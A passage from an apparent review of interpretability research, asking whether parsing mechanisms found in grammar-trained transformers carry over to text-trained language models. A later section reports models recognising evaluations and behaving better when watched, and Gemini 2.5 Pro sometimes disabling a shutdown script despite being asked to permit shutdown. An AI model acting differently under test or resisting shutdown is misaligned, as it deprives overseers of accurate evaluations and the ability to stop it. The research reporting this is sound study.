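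At every layer, they then replaced the model's vectors for the input with DISCOVER's imitations. The best roles differed by task. In the English tasks, the roles described a word's grammatical position, for example as an adjective that modifies the object. Each vector also had to include the earlier words and their relation to the current word. With these roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

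McCoy and colleagues next edited the vectors to move phrases. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, such edits gave the intended answer 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. When moving a relative clause required the verb inside it to change from singular to plural, the model made the change. Across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, the edits gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

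Changing only the vectors of the words that moved was much less effective, so the model evidently also stores information about structure at other positions in the sentence. In a further test, edits based on phrase structure worked, while edits based on word order alone mostly failed.

DISCOVER does not explain how GPT-OSS finds the phrases. The formula received each word's role from a parsing program that the researchers wrote, whereas GPT-OSS has to work out the structure from the words. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. A set of roles that works may also contain more information than the model represents, because DISCOVER can ignore distinctions it does not need.

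### Boundaries and layers

Allen-Zhu and Li's grammar-trained models attended from the end of one phrase to the end of another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a looser parallel in a language model, where a mechanism makes most heads in one layer attend to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks. These symbols often mark the ends of sentences or phrases, and the vectors the heads move from them also seem to concern punctuation and boundaries.

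The comparison is limited because a head can recognise a comma from the token itself, while no special symbol marks the end of a phrase in a cfg3 string. A closer match would require evidence that heads attend to phrase ends without punctuation, such as *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet are*.

Large language models also partly resemble Parley's transformers in how their layers divide the work. Parley interpreted the first half of his transformers as building phrases that the second half needs to predict the missing symbol well. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, also found two phases in large language models, but there a small set of components, mostly in early layers, was enough to recover the model's most likely next tokens, and later layers refined the probabilities.

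*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly finds that deeper language models seem to use their extra layers for finer adjustments to the residual stream rather than for new kinds of computation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each added layer handles a higher level of the parse tree. But both studies concern computation in general, and a small part of a large network could still build phrases layer by layer without changing the overall pattern much.

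### Errors in the training data

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that corrupting just 10% of the training data made their models much better at completing strings whose opening contained random errors. These models developed what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch" between producing correct strings and producing faulty ones. In a more direct comparison of behaviour, they report similar switching in GPT-3 and Llama, which were trained on ordinary text.

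The match covers only part of the original finding. Researchers trained one version of the grammar models on clean data and another on corrupted data, which showed that the errors caused the improvement. GPT-3 and Llama have no version trained on error-free text for comparison, so their mode switching is consistent with the same cause but does not test it.

Similar behaviour does not require a similar mechanism either. A model trained on both careful and careless writing can improve its predictions by estimating which kind of text it has been given. Suppose that 10% of documents are careless and contain a mistake in one word out of 20, and the rest contain one in 1,000. The probability that a document is careless rises from 10% to about 44% if its first 40 words include one mistake, and to about 98% if they include two. A good predictor should therefore switch abruptly from predicting correct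 text to predicting more errors.

To do this, a model has to recognise mistakes, but many mistakes in ordinary text are misspellings or unlikely pairs of neighbouring words, which it could detect without parsing. Some errors in a cfg3 string, by contrast, can be detected only from a long stretch of the string. A closer comparison would use English errors that depend on phrase structure, such as *the keys to the cabinet is*, where the verb agrees with *cabinet* instead of *keys*, and test whether the same internal signal switches the mode in both kinds of model.

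### Has anyone found the inside-outside algorithm?

None of these studies shows inside-outside computation in a generative model trained on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues found inside-outside probabilities in models trained on text from a probabilistic grammar. Hewitt and Manning found parse trees in BERT, which was trained on ordinary text, but BERT fills in missing words rather than generating text, and the trees do not contain the probabilities of alternative parses. The edits to phrases in GPT-OSS show that a generative model uses structural information, but they do not identify the algorithm that produces it.

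To find the algorithm, researchers would have to look for the competing readings of an ambiguous sentence. In "I saw him with the binoculars", a model that uses the algorithm should represent both possible phrases and give each a weight that combines the words inside it with the surrounding context. Changing one of these weights should change the probabilities of later words by the amount the algorithm predicts. To calculate that amount for English, researchers would first need a good enough probabilistic grammar.

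## How far do these explanations reach into model behaviour in general?

Without a complete grammar of English to test against, the claim that text-trained models parse as grammar-trained ones do rests partly on an argument from one to the other. In full, the argument runs:

1. A model trained on a grammar uses algorithm X.
2. Ordinary text poses the same problem as the grammar.
3. Training on ordinary text favours the same solution.
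4. The solution survives in larger models trained on mixed data.
5. So models trained on ordinary text use X.

If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

### Which algorithm is X?

Researchers can generalize only what they have established in the small model. For the cfg3 grammars, the probe results and attention patterns are consistent with dynamic programming, but also with simpler parsers. More generally, several explanations can fit one network equally well.

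Someone defending these explanations can make a narrower claim about what the model does. Cutting a single attention link reduced typed-bracket models to chance performance, so "the model retrieves the innermost open bracket through attention" is much better supported than "the model runs the inside-outside algorithm". But the narrower claim explains less of how models handle English, where no symbol marks the earlier word that the model has to retrieve.

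### Does ordinary text pose the same problem?

Unlike the cfg3 grammars, English has a few very common constructions, many rare ones, and clauses inside clauses. The unequal frequencies matter for learning, since Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that transformers learned two levels together when a few rules had nearly all the probability. Researchers can test whether these differences undermine the explanation by adding recursion and unequal probabilities to a grammar one at a time and checking whether the mechanism is still there.

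Meaning is harder to add. Readers know about birds and binoculars, so they attach the last phrase to *saw* in "I saw the bird with the binoculars" and to *bird* in "I saw the bird with the broken wing". In a basic probabilistic grammar, the choice of final noun doesn't depend on where the phrase attaches, so the inside-outside algorithm would give the same attachment odds for both sentences. Overall, such a grammar loses a lot of information. The perplexities that Jumelet and Zuidema report imply that the same kind of model predicted real sentences with about 0.75 bits per word less uncertainty than sentences from their grammar.

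Meaning could still fit into the same algorithm if the model had more specific symbols, such as "noun phrase about an animal", and better weights for combining them. But this makes the premise harder to test, because almost any behaviour would be compatible with it unless researchers specified the symbols and weights in advance.

Some constructions are also beyond any context-free grammar. In Swiss German, a series of nouns can come before a series of verbs, with the first noun belonging to the first verb and the second noun to the second, so the dependencies cross. A stack would return the nouns in the wrong order, because it returns the most recent item first. Attention can read any earlier position, so a mechanism that retrieves words by attention could handle crossing as well as nesting. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the Shuffle language that helped most with learning English also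 allows crossing, and no context-free grammar can generate it. For ordinary text, flexible retrieval may therefore matter more than anything specific to nested phrases.

### Would training on text favour the same solution?

A model trained only on a hard grammar has nothing else to learn, but predicting ordinary text takes many skills, and a model can reduce its error for a long time by improving the easier ones. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), Allen-Zhu gives the example of networks like Mamba, which often reach a lower error early in training by memorising quickly but do poorly on complex reasoning.

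Allen-Zhu's later experiments provide the strongest objection to this premise. In Part 4.2 (2026), he tested models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text. One prompt lists three people's birth years, then names three more people and states whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing out any steps. Almost every model scored close to the one-third expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models could read the prompt, since they found a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time when there was no unrelated text.

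Yet a transformer with under 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a similar multi-step lookup when its training data consisted of such problems. The architecture can therefore learn the skill, even though training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text barely produced it. By the same reasoning, a small transformer's success at learning to parse a cfg3 grammar doesn't show that it would learn to parse from English text. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the two-step lookup, and recommends adding reasoning examples early in training.

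Grammar is a more favourable case than birth years, because every sentence is an example of it and current models do well on agreement. But Linzen and colleagues found that shortcuts give the right answer in around 95% of ordinary agreement cases, and Qin and colleagues found that models learned the nested rule for questions only when the training data included centre-embedded sentences. Whether training on text favours the nested rule therefore depends on how often the text contains sentences where the shortcuts fail. Researchers could count those sentences in a training set, vary their number and check whether the mechanism changes.

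### Do results from small models survive at scale?

Allen-Zhu also has the best evidence for an optimistic answer. His small synthetic tasks had led him to *Canon layers*, an addition to the transformer that builds on the surprising success of uniform attention. A Canon layer mixes each position's vector with those of the three positions before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃,

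where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the w's are learned. He then trained 64 larger models on one to two trillion tokens to check what the small ones had predicted. Some were transformers and others were *linear models*, which, like Mamba, replace attention with a memory of fixed size.

| Finding below 100 million parameters | Outcome at 1.3 to 8 billion |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Confirmed at every size |
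| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches more elaborate ones | Confirmed on standard benchmarks |
| Transformers can reason through more steps than linear models | Unclear, because nearly all models guess at two steps |

At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Allen-Zhu had earlier compared designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research, but most of the differences were indistinguishable from noise. The small synthetic tasks had therefore predicted an improvement that a much more expensive experiment on real text could not detect.

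These successes concern which architecture performs better, and a design can help two models for different reasons. Only one of Allen-Zhu's five synthetic tasks involves a grammar, and the large-scale tests measured knowledge, common sense, retrieval and reasoning rather than parsing. He also avoided tasks that emphasise inputs longer than those in training, because the results vary too much between random seeds to rank architectures. But researchers need tests on unfamiliar inputs to identify the algorithm a model uses.

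### The case for simplified models

One defence of using synthetic tasks is that science regularly studies simplified systems. Allen-Zhu compares his tasks to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which remove complications so that the underlying principles become visible.

A physicist who can explain how a block slides without friction can add a term for friction and predict how a real block will move, but nobody can yet extend an account of a cfg3 model to cover meaning, rare constructions and the many other things a text-trained model learns. Until someone can, grammar-trained models are useful for explaining text-trained models only if they lead to testable predictions about them. For example, the cfg3 models stored a phrase's symbol at its last token. If text-trained models did the same with sentences, the vector at the full stop should encode the sentence's structure. McCoy, Soulos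 and colleagues found mainly word order there, although their test may have missed structure that the models use for other purposes.

Other findings from small models have proved useful beyond those models. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer transformers, and researchers later found them in much larger ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better *state-space models*, the family of networks that includes Mamba.

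Researchers disagree about how often to expect these explanations to generalise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) warn that toy models and very small language models are so far from current ones that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". They accept that such projects can be excellent but want a more convincing case for each one. They also argue that work on models unlike future systems contributes mostly by showing which methods work. Grammar-trained models suit that purpose because researchers know what a method should find. For instance, Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on formal languages and found readable features that had little effect on the output. This was easy to establish because the grammar determined what should come next.

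### Behaviour with no known algorithm

Even if all four premises were true, they would apply only to tasks with a known solution. The inside-outside algorithm gives the correct probability of the next symbol and a list of intermediate quantities to look for in the model. Researchers have neither the correct probabilities nor such a list for much of what language models do.

One example is a model recognising that it is being evaluated. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with *natural language autoencoders*, the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns a vector from inside Claude into a written description, and a second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original vector. In some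 tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt. Such checks can make a finding credible, but they are weaker than those available for bracket strings, where anyone can check a probe's depth reading by counting the brackets. Developers know whether a conversation was a test, but this does not tell them what the model's vectors encode about it. There is also no textbook procedure for telling tests from real use. In theory, there is a best estimate of whether a conversation is a test for any given mixture of tests and real conversations, but nobody can write down that mixture the way researchers write down a grammar.

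Researchers can intervene on a model without knowing the algorithm it uses. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's vectors, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases, so the direction evidently affected what the model did. But the subtraction only partly removed the recognition, and researchers cannot calculate exactly how close 8% is to the rate in real use.

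### Explaining a skill and predicting behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues judge an understanding of mechanisms partly by whether it predicts behaviour. A complete explanation of subject-verb agreement would predict which verb form a model gives higher probability, but not whether the model follows an instruction.

Nanda and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems at a computer terminal, and told it that the system would shut down before the model finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". Nothing suggests that it misread this sentence. Its written reasoning showed that it could not reconcile the instruction to finish the problems with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the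 model always complied.

They explained the behaviour, and predicted how to change it, without looking inside the model. Understanding how the model parses sentences would not have helped, although it might help predict other failures, such as misreading an instruction in which several clauses separate a verb from its subject.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps predict its behaviour only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Explanations of a model's internal workings may therefore become more important for predicting behaviour, but they would have to cover how a model chooses between conflicting goals as well as how it reads a sentence.

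### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Research on grammar-trained models fits most naturally into the larger goal of completely describing a network's computation, but two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that progress towards it has disappointed them, and that most existing methods struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Their team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. On one such task, they expected probes based on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

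If they are right, a study of a cfg3 model needs a purpose beyond fully explaining that model. It could test a method that researchers want to use on larger models, or lead to a prediction about those larger models.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original goal. He argues that methods that work for unknown reasons can fail without warning, and that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to apply to future systems that differ from today's. He also sees measurable progress. The first explanation of how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team trained new models with most of their weights set to zero, and could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He expects that researchers who fully understood a small model would learn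 from it how to understand the next larger one, which is also the hope behind much of the work on grammars.

One reader replied that a person could never keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Grammar-trained models would be a good place to look for the first score above zero, since researchers can compare an explanation with the grammar's exact probabilities as well as with the model's behaviour.

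### Are networks easier to read than researchers thought?

Part of the pessimism comes from the observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for this. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counts their positive and negative responses separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He thinks neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things because they pick up new responses by association with earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain *iy*.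 Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Two related studies provide more specific evidence:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its error rose by only 2.9%. From short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. They also found some neurons that do have unrelated jobs.
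- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name *John* both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

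If these findings hold up, researchers could look for grammatical mechanisms in a model's neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B shows that this can work. But all three studies examine neurons in feed-forward layers and leave out attention, which a model needs to connect the distant parts of a phrase.

The connections between readable parts can also be misleading. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give an example in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English and code. They calculated the direct effect of each token or feature on every other through the residual stream. The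 strongest connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse. It probably exists because thousands of tokens share a residual stream of 256 numbers, so the model cannot set each connection independently.

This is consistent with the neuron studies, because the path from "IN" to "utions" does not pass through any neuron. If both are right, researchers could interpret the parts of a network but not work out its algorithm from the connections alone.

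Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, which raised the error by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1 nats but still left about 50 million connections, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that a different way of dividing up the model would leave fewer.

To find out how much of this clutter comes from learning many things at once, researchers could train a transformer of the same size on a single grammar and count the connections it needs. If it needed far fewer than the text-trained model, the clear mechanisms in grammar-trained models might come partly from having only one task. That would count against the premise that a solution survives mixed data. If it needed a similar number, researchers would have a model that is as cluttered as a text-trained one, but with a known grammar they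 could check their explanations against.
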